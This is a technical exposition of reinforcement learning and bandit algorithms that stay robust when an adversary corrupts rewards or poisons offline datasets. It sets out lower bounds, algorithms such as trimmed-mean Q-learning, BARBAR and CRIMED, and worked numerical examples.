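Every estimate is wrong by at least 0.52 in one of the two environments. Since the data have the same distribution in both, any method has at least a 50% chance of an error that large in one of them. Maity and Mitra use a general inequality that gives a slightly weaker result. For every method and any amount of data, there is an environment in which the error exceeds a constant times σ√ε/(1 − γ) with probability at least 1/4. With these numbers, their proof gives an error of 0.25. The result applies even if the learner sees a reward for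 every action in every state at each step, so better exploration can't avoid it.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because the same mistake about the reward recurs at every future step. With γ = 0.99, the true Q-values would be +5.2 and −5.2, but the observed rewards would not change.

Maity and Mitra's bound is about estimating a value, since a learner with only one action cannot choose wrongly. Suppose we add a second action that always gives a reward of 0, and the adversary doesn't corrupt its rewards. The learner should take the original action in the good environment and the second action in the bad one, but it still can't tell which environment it is in. A wrong choice loses 0.052 in reward per step, so in one of the environments the learner loses at least 0.026 per step on average.

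A more aggressive adversary can hide a larger difference at the same contamination rate. The true distributions in the table are only a quarter as far apart as the matching condition allows, which is enough to show how the error scales. Suppose instead that the good environment gives a reward of +5 in one step out of 24 and the adversary reports −5 in every step it corrupts, with the signs reversed in the bad environment. In either environment, the learner then observes +5 in 4% of steps and −5 in another 4%. The standard deviation of the true rewards is still just under 1, but the true Q-values are now about +2.08 in the good environment and −2.08 in the bad one.

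### How trimming limits the damage

After each step, Q-learning updates the estimate for the action it took:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where α is a step size between 0 and 1, r is the reward, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. In the ordinary algorithm, r is the reward just observed, so one false reward of a million can ruin the estimate. Maity and Mitra replace r with a trimmed mean of all the rewards the learner has seen for that action in that state.

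The method splits these rewards into two halves. It uses the first half to set a lower and an upper limit that cut off the most extreme values at each end, in a proportion several times larger than ε. It then moves every reward in the second half that falls outside the limits to the nearest limit, and averages that half.

The remaining error is of order σ√ε, for the same reason that the adversary in the lower bound uses rewards of size σ/√ε. If honest rewards have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, at most 4% of them can be 5 or more away from 0. With ε = 0.04, the learner can trim false rewards far beyond 5, but it cannot distinguish false rewards of about 5 from rare honest ones. These false rewards make up 4% of the data, so they can move the average by about 0.04 × 5 = 0.2, which is √0.04. In the table above, 96% of the observed rewards are 0, so the trimmed mean is 0. This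 gives a Q-value of 0, which is wrong by 0.52 in either environment, and no other estimate has a smaller worst-case error.

A trimmed mean can still fail, either because the learner has too little data on an action or because it had an unlucky sample. Maity and Mitra therefore add a threshold to limit the damage from these rare failures. During an initial period, the algorithm sets every reward estimate to 0. After that, it sets an estimate to 0 only if the estimate exceeds the threshold, which shrinks towards a constant as data accumulate. With high probability, no estimate exceeds the threshold after the initial period, so the estimates are usually left unchanged.

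To set the threshold, the algorithm needs upper limits on ε and on the average and standard deviation of the true rewards. A second version doesn't need the limits on the rewards, because its threshold grows as a power of time, such as t⁵. If the true rewards have an average and standard deviation of at most 1,000, a threshold of t⁵ is large enough after four steps.

After T steps, the error consists of a term that shrinks roughly as 1/√T and a permanent term of order

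σ√ε / (λ(1 − γ)),

where λ is the share of steps the learner spends on the least-visited combination of state and action. (For the version that doesn't know the size of the rewards, the permanent term is the same.) This agrees with the lower bound except for λ. If the learner takes some action in only 1% of steps, the guarantee is 100 times weaker. The constants also differ greatly: the analysis of the trimmed mean uses a factor of about 100, against 1/8 in the lower bound. The two results therefore establish how the error scales with ε, but not its actual size.

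In a follow-up, *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, Maity and Mitra remove λ from the permanent term. Their algorithm collects data in batches and updates its Q-values once per batch, using robust averages over the batch. The number of updates grows only as the logarithm of T. Earlier versions updated after every observation, which made each update noisier and the guarantee weaker.

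If the learner knows all rewards lie in a fixed range, the new algorithm uses the ends of that range as its limits. The permanent error in the rewards is then proportional to ε instead of √ε, because a false reward can be wrong by at most the width of the range.

The follow-up also allows the adversary to misreport the next state. In the clickbait example, showing A first always leaves the visitor bored, which makes the second step worth 0.1. If 4% of the reports wrongly describe the visitor as still interested, a state worth 0.6, the site estimates the second step's value as 0.96 × 0.1 + 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.12. The adversary must name a state that exists, so it can't make this error arbitrarily large.

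### Rewards without noise

The permanent error disappears if the true rewards contain no randomness. Suppose an action's true reward is always 0.6 and the adversary controls 40% of the reports. Given enough reports, most are honest and equal to 0.6, so the median is 0.6 whatever the adversary reports. Maity and Mitra point out that Q-learning with medians then achieves the same guarantee as ordinary Q-learning without contamination, for any corrupted fraction ε below 1/2.

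This fits the lower bound, which is proportional to σ and therefore zero here. It also fits the matching condition, because two different fixed rewards are at distance 1, so the adversary needs to control half the data to make them look the same. With noisy rewards, the adversary can pass off its reports as natural variation. In the good environment above, a genuine +5 is rare enough that the learner can't tell it from a fake one, and the median is 0 even though the true average is 0.052. A median doesn't help with clicks either, because the median of zeros and ones shows only which is more common.

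### Finding the best arm

A learner that only has to choose an arm may not need exact values. In *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018) give the example of a researcher who surveys academics to find out which department pays best, although some misreport their salaries. The paper ranks departments by median salary because a few false answers can move an average much further. If salaries range from zero to a million dollars and 10% of answers are false, the average can shift by about 100,000 dollars, but the observed median stays between the 44th and 56th percentiles of the true salaries.

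Even so, the learner can't identify the true median exactly with any amount of data. Suppose the true rewards are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and an adversary with ε = 1/11 adds false rewards spread evenly from −1.1 to −1 and from 1 to 1.1. The learner sees rewards spread evenly from −1.1 to 1.1. The true rewards could fill any interval of length 2 within that range, with the adversary supplying the rest, so the true median could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1.

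Altschuler and colleagues extend the problem to any score that a learner can determine only to within an unavoidable bias U. For two arms with true scores p₁ > p₂ and biases U₁ and U₂, they define the effective gap as

(p₁ − U₁) − (p₂ + U₂).

The effective gap is the difference between two arms' scores after the adversary lowers the better one and raises the worse one as far as it can. If this gap is zero or negative, the adversary can make the arms look equally good, and no algorithm can guarantee more than a 50% chance of picking the better one. With a bias of 0.05 per arm, scores of 0.60 and 0.52 have an effective gap of 0.55 − 0.57 = −0.02, so the learner cannot tell which arm is better. If the lower score is 0.48 instead, the effective gap is 0.55 − 0.53 = 0.02, which is enough for the learner to tell them apart.

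But contamination greatly increases the data needed to separate them. The number of samples needed scales with the inverse square of the effective gap, up to logarithmic factors. Contamination reduces the gap from 0.12 to 0.02, so the learner needs about 36 times as many samples.

An adversary with ε = 1/11 can cause a bias of 0.05 in click rates. The method of Altschuler and colleagues doesn't cover clicks, because it requires scores that a median can identify. In *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination*, Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues (2021) instead rank arms by their averages, which they estimate with a trimmed mean. They too have to assume that the best arm's range of possible scores doesn't overlap with any other arm's.

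Altschuler and colleagues also compare adversaries with different powers. If the rewards an adversary controls are chosen at random, knowing all past and future rewards gives it no advantage over an adversary that fixes its false distributions in advance. If the adversary can make corruption more likely for some reward values than for others, the bias can nearly double. For the click rates above, the bias would rise from 0.05 to 0.09, and the learner could no longer distinguish 0.60 from 0.48.

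All these limits assume a worst-case adversary. If the false rewards come from the same distribution for every arm, the observed medians stay in the same order as the true ones, except that some may become equal. To hide the best arm, the adversary has to treat the arms differently.

Some standard algorithms need little modification. Successive elimination samples all remaining arms in turn and drops an arm once its estimate is clearly below the best estimate. Altschuler and colleagues show that it still works with medians and some extra samples at the start. But several faster algorithms don't carry over, because they may drop the best arm as long as a nearly equal one remains. Suppose three arms have scores of 0.60, 0.52 and 0.44, each with a bias of 0.05. An algorithm might drop the first in favour of the second, and later the second in favour of the third, because it can't separate either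 pair. It would be left with the third arm, even though it could have told the first and third apart by comparing them directly.

### Regret when the arms are far enough apart

A learner that has to earn reward while it learns can still keep its regret low if the arms differ enough. In *CRIMED*, Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues (2023) calculate how often it has to try an inferior arm. They measure regret in true rewards and assume the learner knows ε.

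Their bound uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much evidence an average observation from one distribution provides against another. It is zero only when the distributions are identical. Let P be the true reward distribution of an inferior arm, and P′ any distribution the learner considers possible whose average is at least that of the best arm. Agrawal and colleagues define

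D = min KL((1 − ε)P + εQ, (1 − ε)P′ + εQ′),

where the minimum is over P′ and both false distributions, Q and Q′. In other words, they look for the environment in which the inferior arm would be at least as good as the best one and, with an adversary in each environment, the data would be hardest to tell apart. If D is zero, the two environments are an indistinguishable pair.

Any algorithm that does reasonably well in every environment and against every adversary must choose the worse arm at least about log T / D times in T rounds when facing the worst adversary. Multiplying this count by the gap between the arms' averages gives the regret from that arm. Without contamination, the formula reduces to the classical bound.

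For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation 1, D is zero if the gap is at most

Δmin = 2Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε))),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. Δmin is about 0.10 for ε = 0.04, 0.64 for ε = 0.2 and 1.9 for ε = 0.4. It is also the modulus of continuity for these rewards, twice the error given for them in the first table. In a run of a million rounds, the formula gives these minimum numbers of times the learner has to choose the inferior arm:

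| Gap between the arms | D, honest data | Choices, honest data | D, ε = 0.04 | Choices, ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 2,800 | 0 | No logarithmic limit possible |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 690 | 0.003 | 4,600 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 110 | 0.056 | 250 |

With a gap of 0.1, regret grows in proportion to T in at least one of the two environments, as it did with click rates of 0.5 and 0.6. With a gap of 0.2, regret can grow logarithmically, but the learner needs almost seven times as many trials of the worse arm as it would with unpoisoned data.

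The worst adversary slows learning by limiting how much the learner can infer from any one observation. With honest data and a gap of 0.5, a single very high reward can be strong evidence that an arm is the better one. An adversary with ε = 0.04 can add enough false high rewards to the worse arm that no observation changes the odds by more than a factor of about 1.5. The learner therefore can't decide which arm is better after a single observation, even when the gap is very large.

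CRIMED, the algorithm the paper is named after, matches the lower bound exactly as T grows, for normal rewards with a known variance and gaps above Δmin. It works for any ε below 1/2. It estimates each arm's average by its median, which equals the average for a normal distribution and shifts less under contamination than any other estimate. For each arm, it multiplies the number of times it has chosen the arm by D, calculated from the observed medians, and adds the logarithm of that number. It then chooses the arm with the lowest total. When calculating D, it adds Δmin to the observed gap, because the worst adversary can bring two medians that much closer together. An arm that looks inferior is tried again whenever the evidence against it is small compared with the logarithm of the leading arm's count, which leads to about log T / D trials in all.

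## What does a limited corruption budget cost an online learner?

An adversary with a limited corruption budget can make two environments look the same to the learner only until the budget runs out, whereas one with a constant contamination rate can do so forever. The damage under a budget therefore depends on how long the budget lasts and how well the learner recovers.

### Hiding the better arm until the budget runs out

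Suppose arm 1 has a mean reward of 0.5, while arm 2 has a mean reward of 0.6 in one world and 0.4 in the other. A weak adversary makes arm 2's mean reward appear to be 0.5 in both worlds. If the rewards are clicks, it hides one in six clicks in the first world and turns one in six non-clicks into clicks in the second. Either change uses an average of 0.1 units of budget per round, so a budget of C lasts about 10C rounds.

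As with World A and World B, the learner can't tell the two worlds apart during those rounds, and each round adds 0.1 to the sum of its expected regrets in them. Over 10C rounds the sum reaches 0.1 × 10C = C, so the expected regret in at least one world is C/2 or more. With C = 100, the learner can't tell the worlds apart for about 1,000 rounds, and its expected regret in at least one of them is 50 or more.

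The total reward the learner loses to this attack doesn't depend on the gap between the arms. If arm 2's average reward were 0.51 or 0.49, the adversary could hide the difference for ten times as long, but the learner would lose a tenth as much reward with each mistake.

An adversary can double the bound by altering both arms, because the budget counts only the largest change in each round. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, and the adversary swaps the two rewards in a random half of the rounds. Both arms then appear to give 1 half the time, whichever arm is better. A budget of C lasts about 2C rounds, and the learner loses about C in reward in at least one of the two possible worlds, even if it knows C.

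All these losses are measured in true rewards. If C stays fixed while T grows, the average loss per round still goes to zero. But if C is a tenth of T, the hiding in the first example lasts for the whole run and the bound becomes 0.05T, the same as under constant contamination with click rates of 0.5 and 0.6.

### Misleading a learner that has almost stopped testing

If regret is measured with the altered rewards, the learner in the first example has none, since both arms appear to yield 0.5. To cause regret by that measure, the adversary has to leave a real difference between the arms visible and hope that the learner misses it. Lykouris and colleagues, who measure regret this way, prove that an adversary can do this to any learner whose expected regret on honest data grows only as log T.

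Their proof starts from an honest environment in which arm 1 pays 0.4 and arm 2 pays 0.5. A learner with logarithmic regret can try arm 1 at most a constant multiple of log T times. They then divide the run into stretches, each ending at three times its starting round, such as rounds 1,000 to 3,000 and 3,000 to 9,000. The number of stretches also grows as log T, so at least one of them, from round n to round 3n, must contain only a constant number of trials of arm 1 on average.

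Suppose next that arm 1 really pays 0.6. The adversary makes it appear to pay 0.4 for the first n rounds, at a cost of about 0.2 per round, and then stops. From then on, only the rare trials of arm 1 can reveal the change. With some probability these trials happen to turn out as badly as before, and the learner stays with arm 2:

| Rounds | Arm 1 appears to pay | Arm 2 pays | Regret in altered rewards | Regret in true rewards |
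|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to n | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1n | 0.1n |
| n to 3n | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2n | 0.2n |
| Total | | | 0.1n | 0.3n |

The learner can't recover this loss after round 3n, because arm 1 is better by either measure. The adversary has used about 0.2n of its corruption budget, so the regret is proportional to the corruption.

The probability of this outcome doesn't shrink as T grows, but it can be tiny. A learner that tests arm 1 as rarely as the classical bound allows still tests it about 55 times between rounds n and 3n. The proof's lower bound on the probability is then below 10⁻¹⁹. The theorem shows how regret scales with corruption in the unluckiest runs, but it shows little about a typical run.

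Learners that permanently drop arms are much easier to mislead. Successive elimination relies on a short initial phase, and Lykouris and colleagues point out that an adversary can make it drop the best arm by corrupting a number of early rounds proportional to log T. The algorithm never tries that arm again, so its regret then grows in proportion to T.

### Elimination in layers

If the learner knows C, it can protect successive elimination by requiring stronger evidence before it eliminates an arm. A budget of C can shift the average of n rewards by at most C/n, so the learner adds C/n to the usual margin of error. With C = 100 and rewards between 0 and 1, this extra margin is 2 after 50 trials of an arm, which is too wide to support any conclusion, but it falls to 0.05 after 2,000 trials. The regret is then at most about C plus the usual logarithmic term for each inferior arm, but the learner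 needs the extra trials even if nobody attacks.

Lykouris and colleagues avoid this by running a fast and a slow copy of the algorithm. In each round, the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. Each copy learns only from the rounds in which the learner uses it. The slow copy therefore encounters at most one unit of corruption on average, and fewer than eight with 99% probability, so a small extra margin is enough. Whenever the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy drops it too. If the fast copy has wrongly dropped the best arm, it eventually loses its remaining arms this way, and the learner falls back on the slow copy's choice.

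To handle an unknown C, the full algorithm uses about log T layers and picks layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). If C is 100, layer 7 runs in one round out of 128 and receives less than one unit of corruption on average. The algorithm doesn't have to identify layer 7 in advance, because every layer can remove arms from all faster layers. The first layer slow enough for the actual corruption therefore eventually corrects the faster ones.

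The correction takes time, though. While a reliable layer collects the trials it needs to drop an inferior arm, the faster layers may choose that arm up to about KC times as often, where K is the number of arms. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is therefore at most

KC × Σ 1/Δᵢ,

where Δᵢ is the gap between arm i and the best arm and the sum runs over the inferior arms. Lykouris and colleagues prove this for altered rewards and note that it also holds for true ones, because the two measures differ by at most about C.

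The layers protect only against a weak adversary, one that cannot see which arm the learner chooses before corrupting the reward. Once the fast layers have dropped an arm, the learner chooses it only when a slow layer is running. An adversary who sees the choice can therefore save its whole budget for those rounds.

### Giving bad arms another chance

In the bound of Lykouris and colleagues, corruption multiplies the ordinary regret. Gupta and colleagues replace the product with a sum. Measured in true rewards, the regret of their algorithm, BARBAR, is at most of order

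KC + Σ 1/Δᵢ,

again up to logarithmic factors. With ten arms, gaps of 0.1 and C = 100, the earlier formula gives 90,000 and this one gives 1,090, before constants and logarithms.

BARBAR never drops an arm. It works in epochs, each about four times longer than the last when the data are uncorrupted. At the start of each epoch, it estimates every arm's gap from the previous epoch's data alone. It then draws arms at random, each with probability inversely proportional to the square of its estimated gap. An arm with an estimated gap of 0.1 is therefore drawn about 25 times as often as one with an estimated gap of 0.5.

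Random draws limit how much a weak adversary can distort the averages of rarely chosen arms. If it uses C units of corruption in an epoch of N rounds, it can shift any arm's average by at most about 2C/N, beyond ordinary sampling error. A heavily corrupted epoch distorts BARBAR's choices in the next one, but the algorithm then discards the bad data and has tried every arm often enough to recover.

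The factor K comes from how the algorithm recovers. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1, the others give 0, and the adversary makes the good arm look worthless for an entire epoch of about C rounds. BARBAR then treats all arms as equally promising and tries each of them about C times in the next epoch. Only the good arm's trials earn anything, so the learner loses about (K − 1)C in reward. Gupta and colleagues can remove the factor K if the learner knows C, the smallest gap or the best arm's average, but they left the general case open.

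The constants in BARBAR are also large. With ten arms, a million rounds and a 1% chance of failure, the formula for the number of trials gives a first epoch of about 120,000 rounds.

A different kind of algorithm removes the factor K from the average regret. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, reports a result by Zimmert and Seldin for Tsallis-INF, which always keeps some probability on every arm. Its expected regret in altered rewards is at most of order

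K log T/Δ + √(CK log T/Δ),

where Δ is the smallest gap. Switching to true rewards adds at most 2C, so the true regret is at most of order K log T/Δ + C.

The square root of C bound on regret in altered rewards is compatible with the lower bound of Lykouris and colleagues, because theirs concerns single runs and this one concerns the average over all runs. In the table above, a learner that detects the change right after round n ends with a regret of −0.1n in altered rewards. In the average, such runs offset the rare ones in which it has a regret of 0.1n.

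### An adversary that sees the choice

The factor K is unavoidable against a strong adversary. Wang and colleagues prove that such an adversary can force regret of order KC on any bandit algorithm if the run lasts longer than KC rounds. They also give algorithms that match this bound.

Suppose one of ten arms gives a reward of 1, the others give 0, and the corruption budget C is 100. While every arm appears to give 0, the learner cannot tell them apart. In the first 1,000 rounds, at least one arm is tried no more than 100 times on average. If that is the good arm, a strong adversary can hide it using about 100 units of its budget, and the learner loses about 900 in reward. A weak adversary has to hide the good arm in every round, so its budget runs out after 100 rounds. If the learner chooses evenly among the arms, it loses about 90 in those rounds.

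Not knowing C also increases a learner's regret against a strong adversary. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* proves this with two arms and no noise, and the same argument works with the numbers used here. Suppose arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.5, and the learner guarantees a regret of at most 50 on uncorrupted data. If arm 2 gives 0.4, the learner can try it at most 500 times. If arm 2 instead gives 0.6, a strong adversary with a budget of 500 × 0.2 = 100 can make it look like 0.4 in each of those trials. The learner then chooses arm 1 in all other rounds, and its regret over a million rounds is nearly 100,000.

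*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) shows that, in general, if a learner guarantees a regret of R on honest data, a budget of 2R is enough to make its regret grow in proportion to T. For a learner with logarithmic regret, a budget of order log T is therefore enough. A learner can tolerate a larger budget only by testing inferior arms more often, which increases its regret when nobody attacks. A weak adversary can't use this attack on an unpredictable learner, because it would have to spend part of its budget changing rewards in every round. This is why BARBAR and the layered algorithm work without being given C.

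### Linear bandits

A website with thousands of articles can't test each one thoroughly. It can instead describe each article by d numbers, such as its length and how much it covers each topic, and assume that the average reward is a weighted sum of them. In this setup, called a linear bandit, the learner has to estimate only d weights, and each reward also gives it information about similar articles. On uncorrupted data, the best guaranteed regret is of order d√T.

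Corruption adds a term to the learner's regret that depends on whether the adversary sees the learner's choice. The table gives the best guaranteed regret, measured in true rewards, up to constants and logarithms. C is the weak measure of corruption in the first column and the strong measure in the second.

| True rewards | Weak adversary | Strong adversary |
|---|---|---|
| The weights stay the same | d√T + √d·C | d√T + dC |
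| An adversary chooses new weights every round | d√T + √d·C | d√T + dC (since October 2026) |

The term dC follows from the same argument as KC. If each of d actions has its own feature, a reward for one gives no information about the others, and the problem is an ordinary bandit with d arms. Jiafan He and colleagues reached the matching upper bound for fixed weights in 2022, by counting rewards less when the learner's current estimate of them is more uncertain.

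The √d against a weak adversary has a different origin. In d dimensions, there can be exponentially many actions whose features overlap by only about 1/√d. If the best action has reward 1, each of the others has reward at most about 1/√d, and those small rewards are the only clue to which action is best. An adversary can cancel them with about 1/√d of corruption per round, so a budget of C lasts about √d·C rounds. During those rounds, the learner has to search for the best action by trial and error, and loses nearly 1 in reward per round.

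Liu and colleagues match this bound with an algorithm that works in epochs, each twice as long as the last. At the start of an epoch, the learner calculates a probability for each remaining action, chosen so that the resulting data will give good estimates of all their rewards. In each round, it independently draws an action using these probabilities. At the end of the epoch, it drops actions that are clearly worse, allowing an extra margin for corruption. Setting this margin requires knowing C.

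Earlier elimination algorithms were almost the same, but they fixed only how often to try each action in an epoch, so a learner could try the actions in a predictable order. Liu and colleagues prove that every deterministic algorithm has regret of order d√T + dC, even against a weak adversary. With d = 100, choosing actions at random therefore reduces the regret added by each unit of corruption from order 100 to order 10.

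When the weights change from round to round, Liu and colleagues could guarantee only √(d³T) + dC against a strong adversary, a bound whose first term is √d times too large. They left open whether a learner could do better, and Di and Gu showed in October 2026 that it could. Their algorithm assigns each action a radius that never shrinks and uses these radii to limit how far one reward can move the estimates, rather than dividing rewards by the probability of the action. The learner must know C. For general sets of actions, the algorithm must consider exponentially many actions, and an efficient one with the same guarantee is not yet known.

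Rewards with rare extreme values make corruption harder to handle. Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, study this case for fixed weights, a strong adversary and available actions that may change every round. They assume that the noise has a finite moment of order 1 + a, where a is between 0 and 1. At a = 1 the variance is finite, and smaller values allow more extreme noise. Measured in true rewards, the regret is at most of order

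d·T^(1/(1+a)) + d·T^((1−a)/(2(1+a)))·C

for C of at least 1. At a = 1 this is d√T + dC. At a = 1/2, in a run of a million rounds, the noise term is ten times larger than that, and so is the guaranteed cost of each unit of corruption.

Tani and Futami's algorithm limits the influence of any reward far from its prediction, and gives less weight to a reward when the action's features are unfamiliar. In their March 2026 analysis, the algorithm needs a constant amount of computation per round, whereas the previous method for corruption and heavy-tailed noise had to reprocess all past data every round.

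### When the learner sees every reward

In prediction with expert advice, the learner sees after each round the reward every option would have given. For example, an investor who follows one of N trading strategies can look up how all the others did. The learner doesn't have to try an option to learn about it, so an adversary can't exploit the fact that some options are rarely tried. Seeing the learner's choice also doesn't help the adversary conceal the true rewards.

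Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, prove that the best guaranteed regret in true rewards is of order

log N/Δ + C.

The regret bound doesn't depend on T, because the learner can stop making mistakes without continuing to test the options. It grows only logarithmically with the number of options. The term C is unavoidable because an adversary can again hide which option is better until its budget runs out.

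A calculation shows why the damage can stay this small. Suppose two options have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and for the first 100 rounds an adversary reports 0 for the better one and 1 for the worse one. The worse option's total reported reward is then 100 higher. Uncorrupted rewards shrink that lead by an average of 0.1 per round, so the better option catches up after about another 1,000 rounds. A learner that always picks the option with the higher total loses an average of 0.1 in each of about 1,100 rounds, or about 110. If the gap between the average rewards were smaller, recovery would take longer, but the learner would lose less in each round.

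Amir and colleagues reach their bound with multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm that chooses each option with a probability proportional to

exp(ηₜ × total observed reward), where ηₜ = √(log N/t).

It does not need to know C or Δ. Online mirror descent, a closely related algorithm, instead multiplies an option's previous weight by exp(ηₜ × latest reward). The two algorithms are the same when the step size η is fixed, but when it shrinks, mirror descent permanently gives early rewards more influence than later ones. Amir and colleagues prove that its regret can then be of order C/Δ. In the example, the worse option would stay ahead for more than 10,000 rounds, and the learner would lose over 1,000 in reward.

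Ito studies the same problem in altered rewards, which he considers the right measure if corruption affects the experts' predictions themselves and not just what the learner observes. There the best guaranteed regret is of order

log N/Δ + √(C log N/Δ).

With ten options, a gap of 0.1 and C = 1,000, this is about 175, compared with about 1,000 for true rewards, ignoring constants.

To force this regret, Ito's adversary shrinks the gap between the options just enough that the learner can barely find the best one in the time the budget lasts. In the example, it reduces the gap from 0.1 to about 0.015 for 10,000 rounds, which takes about 850 units of budget. A larger gap would let the learner find the best option sooner. A smaller gap would reduce the loss from each mistake, as measured by the altered rewards, and that loss would be zero if the options looked identical.

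In *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, Shibukawa and Ito (2026) extend this result to rewards with rare extreme values, again measuring the budget C by the number of altered rewards. If the rewards have a finite moment of order 1 + a, the corruption term grows as C^(1/(1+a)). At a = 1 this is the square root of C, as before. At a = 1/2, a budget 1,000 times larger makes the term 100 times larger instead of about 32. Their October 2026 paper proves matching upper and lower bounds for a learner that is given both a and the size of the moment. A learner given neither can come within a factor of order log T of these bounds, and whether it can avoid that factor is still an open question.

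## Why is a fixed dataset more exposed than live interaction?

A fixed dataset is more exposed because the learner can't repeat an action whose records look suspicious, and the adversary sees every choice the data collector made before deciding what to change. Learning a policy only from existing records is called offline reinforcement learning. A hospital, for example, can't let a program experiment on patients, but it may have years of records of what its doctors did and how the patients fared. Zhang and colleagues study offline learning for tasks like medical diagnosis and driving, where trial and error could kill people. In their model of a poisoned dataset, the adversary can replace any share ε of the records.

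### Concentrating the attack on one action

Suppose an MDP has 10 states, 5 actions and rewards between 0 and 1, and a dataset of 10,000 records covers the 50 state-action pairs evenly, with 200 records each. An adversary that may replace 1% of the dataset can change 100 records. If it spreads the changes evenly over all pairs, it changes two records per pair and can shift each average reward by at most 0.01. If it makes all the changes to one pair, it controls half of that pair's records and can shift the average by up to 0.5.

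The lower bound of Zhang and colleagues depends on this kind of concentration. In a simplified version, only two pairs, X and Y, give any reward, and a learner can settle on either one and collect its reward at every remaining step. Y is the pair with the fewest records, or any pair if all have equally many.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True average reward of X | 0.25 | 0.25 |
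| True average reward of Y | 0 | 0.5 |
| What the adversary does | Nothing | Changes Y's roughly 100 rewards of 1 to 0 |
| Observed average reward of Y | 0 | 0 |
| Better choice | X | Y |

As with World A and World B, the learner's expected losses in the two environments add up to a fixed amount, here 0.25 per step. In at least one environment, the expected loss is therefore at least 0.125 per step, or 2.5 over 20 steps.

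The same calculation works for any number of pairs d. The least-sampled pair has at most 1/d of the data, so the adversary controls at least a share dε of its records. If Y truly pays dε in Environment 2 and X pays dε/2 in both, the learner loses at least dε/4 per step in one of the environments. In the full proof, the states form a tree. The learner walks down to a leaf and stays there, which leaves it a constant fraction of the H steps in an episode to collect rewards. The loss is therefore of order

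dHε.

In the example, dHε is 50 × 20 × 0.01 = 10, and a quarter of that is 2.5.

Zhang and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, there is some such environment where its chance of avoiding a loss of this order is at most 1/4. The loss isn't certain because Y sometimes has more rewards than the adversary can erase. A slightly weaker attack is much more reliable. If Y's true average reward were 0.45, the adversary could erase all its rewards about 93% of the time with 10,000 records, and almost always with 100,000. More data helps the adversary here because it makes the number of rewards to erase more predictable.

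Sampling every state-action pair equally is the best defence a data collector can plan without knowing the environment, because any other plan leaves some pair with less than 2% of the data. An adversary that knows which pair the collector samples least can choose its target without reading the records, and it doesn't have to change the recorded states or actions.

An adversary who controls half the rewards in both environments can make any two reward distributions look the same. If Y makes up 2% of the dataset, the adversary can therefore make Y's rewards useless as evidence by poisoning 1% of the dataset.

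For tasks with too many states to list, Zhang and colleagues use a linear MDP. It describes each state-action pair by d numbers, called features, where d is the feature dimension. Both the average reward and the transition probabilities are treated as weighted sums of these features. A table of 50 separate pairs is the special case in which each pair has its own feature, so d is 50.

The error from contamination grows by a factor of d here, whereas in many other robust statistics problems it doesn't grow with the dimension. Zhang and colleagues attribute this factor to the number of separate rewards the learner has to estimate, as in the problem with d coins. Once d reaches 1/ε, which is 100 features at a contamination rate of 1%, the adversary can rewrite all the data about one feature.

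### Coverage and robust value iteration

The damage depends on how thinly the data cover the least-sampled state-action pair. Zhang and colleagues measure this coverage with a number ξ. In the tabular case, ξ is that pair's share of the data. With features, ξ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix E[φφᵀ], where φ is the feature vector of a randomly chosen record. It measures how much information the data hold in the direction they cover least. If no feature vector has length greater than 1, ξ is at most 1/d, where d is the number of features. A dataset has uniform coverage if ξ is above zero.

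With uniform coverage, a robust form of value iteration works. It starts at the last step of an episode and moves backwards. Zhang and colleagues split the records at random into H groups, one for each step. For the last step, they fit the recorded rewards to the features with a robust regression, whose error stays limited even if a share ε of the data points is arbitrary. For each earlier step, they add the estimated value of the recorded next state to each reward and fit these sums in the same way. The policy takes the action with the highest estimate in each state. Because each step has its own records, errors in the later estimates are independent of the data used for the earlier ones.

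Compared with the best policy, the loss has a part that shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of records, and a permanent part of order

(σ + H)H²ε/ξ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the rewards. The permanent part doesn't depend on N because the adversary's share of the least-sampled pair is ε/ξ however large the dataset is. With a million records in the example, Y has 20,000 and the adversary can change 10,000 of them, which is still half. If ε exceeds ξ, the adversary can change all of them, and the guarantee becomes empty.

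When ξ is close to 1/d and the noise is moderate, the permanent loss is of order dH³ε. This has the same dependence on d and ε as the lower bound but is larger by a factor of H². The method doesn't require the values of ε or ξ, as long as the regression it uses doesn't require them either.

### Data with gaps

Few real datasets have uniform coverage. Doctors rarely prescribe treatments they expect to fail, so the records contain little data on them. Zhang and colleagues therefore also consider partial coverage, in which the data only have to cover one good policy. They measure this coverage by the relative condition number κ. In a tabular problem, κ is the largest ratio between how often the policy uses a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. If a policy spends 10% of its steps on a pair that makes up 2% of the records, the ratio for that pair is 5.

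The learner now has to be pessimistic. It subtracts a penalty from each estimate, and the penalty is larger for pairs with fewer records. In a table, the part of the penalty that guards against poisoning is of order

H√(ε/ν),

where ν is the pair's share of the data. With ε = 0.01 and ignoring constants, the penalty is 0.14H for a pair with half the data and 0.71H for a pair with 2%. A rarely recorded action must therefore look far better than a common one before the learner chooses it.

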